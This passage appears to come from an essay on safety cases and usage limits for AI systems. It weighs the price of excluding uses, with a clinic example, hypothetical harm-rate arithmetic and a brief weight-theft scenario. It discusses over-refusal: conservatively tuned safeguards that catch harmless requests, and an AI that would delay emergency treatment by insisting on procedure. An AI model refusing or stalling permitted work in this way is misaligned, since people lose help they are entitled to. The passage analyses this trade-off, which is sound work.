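This seems the right division of labour, but the clinic can't check the argument it relies on, because it doesn't have the supplier's weights, training data or internal test results. Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for frontier models have not yet been independently scrutinised, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all, since no safety case can rule out unknown risks and a polished one may give false comfort.

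### The price of exclusion

Every limit on how a system is used also rules out some beneficial uses. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit whose procedures require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, the doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug immediately, and the doctor then writes the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required the prescription first would follow the procedure but delay the treatment.

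The harm done by a wrong exclusion depends on the fallback. Anthropic said in June that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, so that they sometimes caught harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Suppose they trigger in 40 of 1,000 sessions, and only one of the 40 involves attempted misuse. Then 39 people with harmless requests get an answer from a weaker model, which is a nuisance but much better than no answer. But if the clinic's gate wrongly turns a patient away, she may have to wait for her tablets.

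The clinic's invented harm rates can be used to work out when a medicine is worth excluding. Suppose patients ask for a certain medicine 10,000 times a year, and the fallback harms one patient in 100,000. If the assistant is as safe with this medicine as with the others, excluding it adds about 0.09 harms a year. If the assistant would instead harm one patient in 1,000, excluding it prevents about ten. Considering harm alone, the clinic should exclude the medicine unless it is at least about 99 per cent sure that the ordinary rate applies. Taking the clinicians' time into account could still justify keeping the medicine in scope.

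The balance is different for dangers that come from the model itself. Excluding security teams may even increase harm, because Anthropic reports that its models have helped defenders secure critically important software. In the theft example, the one-in-a-million risk would stay the same even if every customer closed its service, as long as the weights still existed. A developer worried about theft would do better to protect the weights or keep dangerous knowledge out of them.
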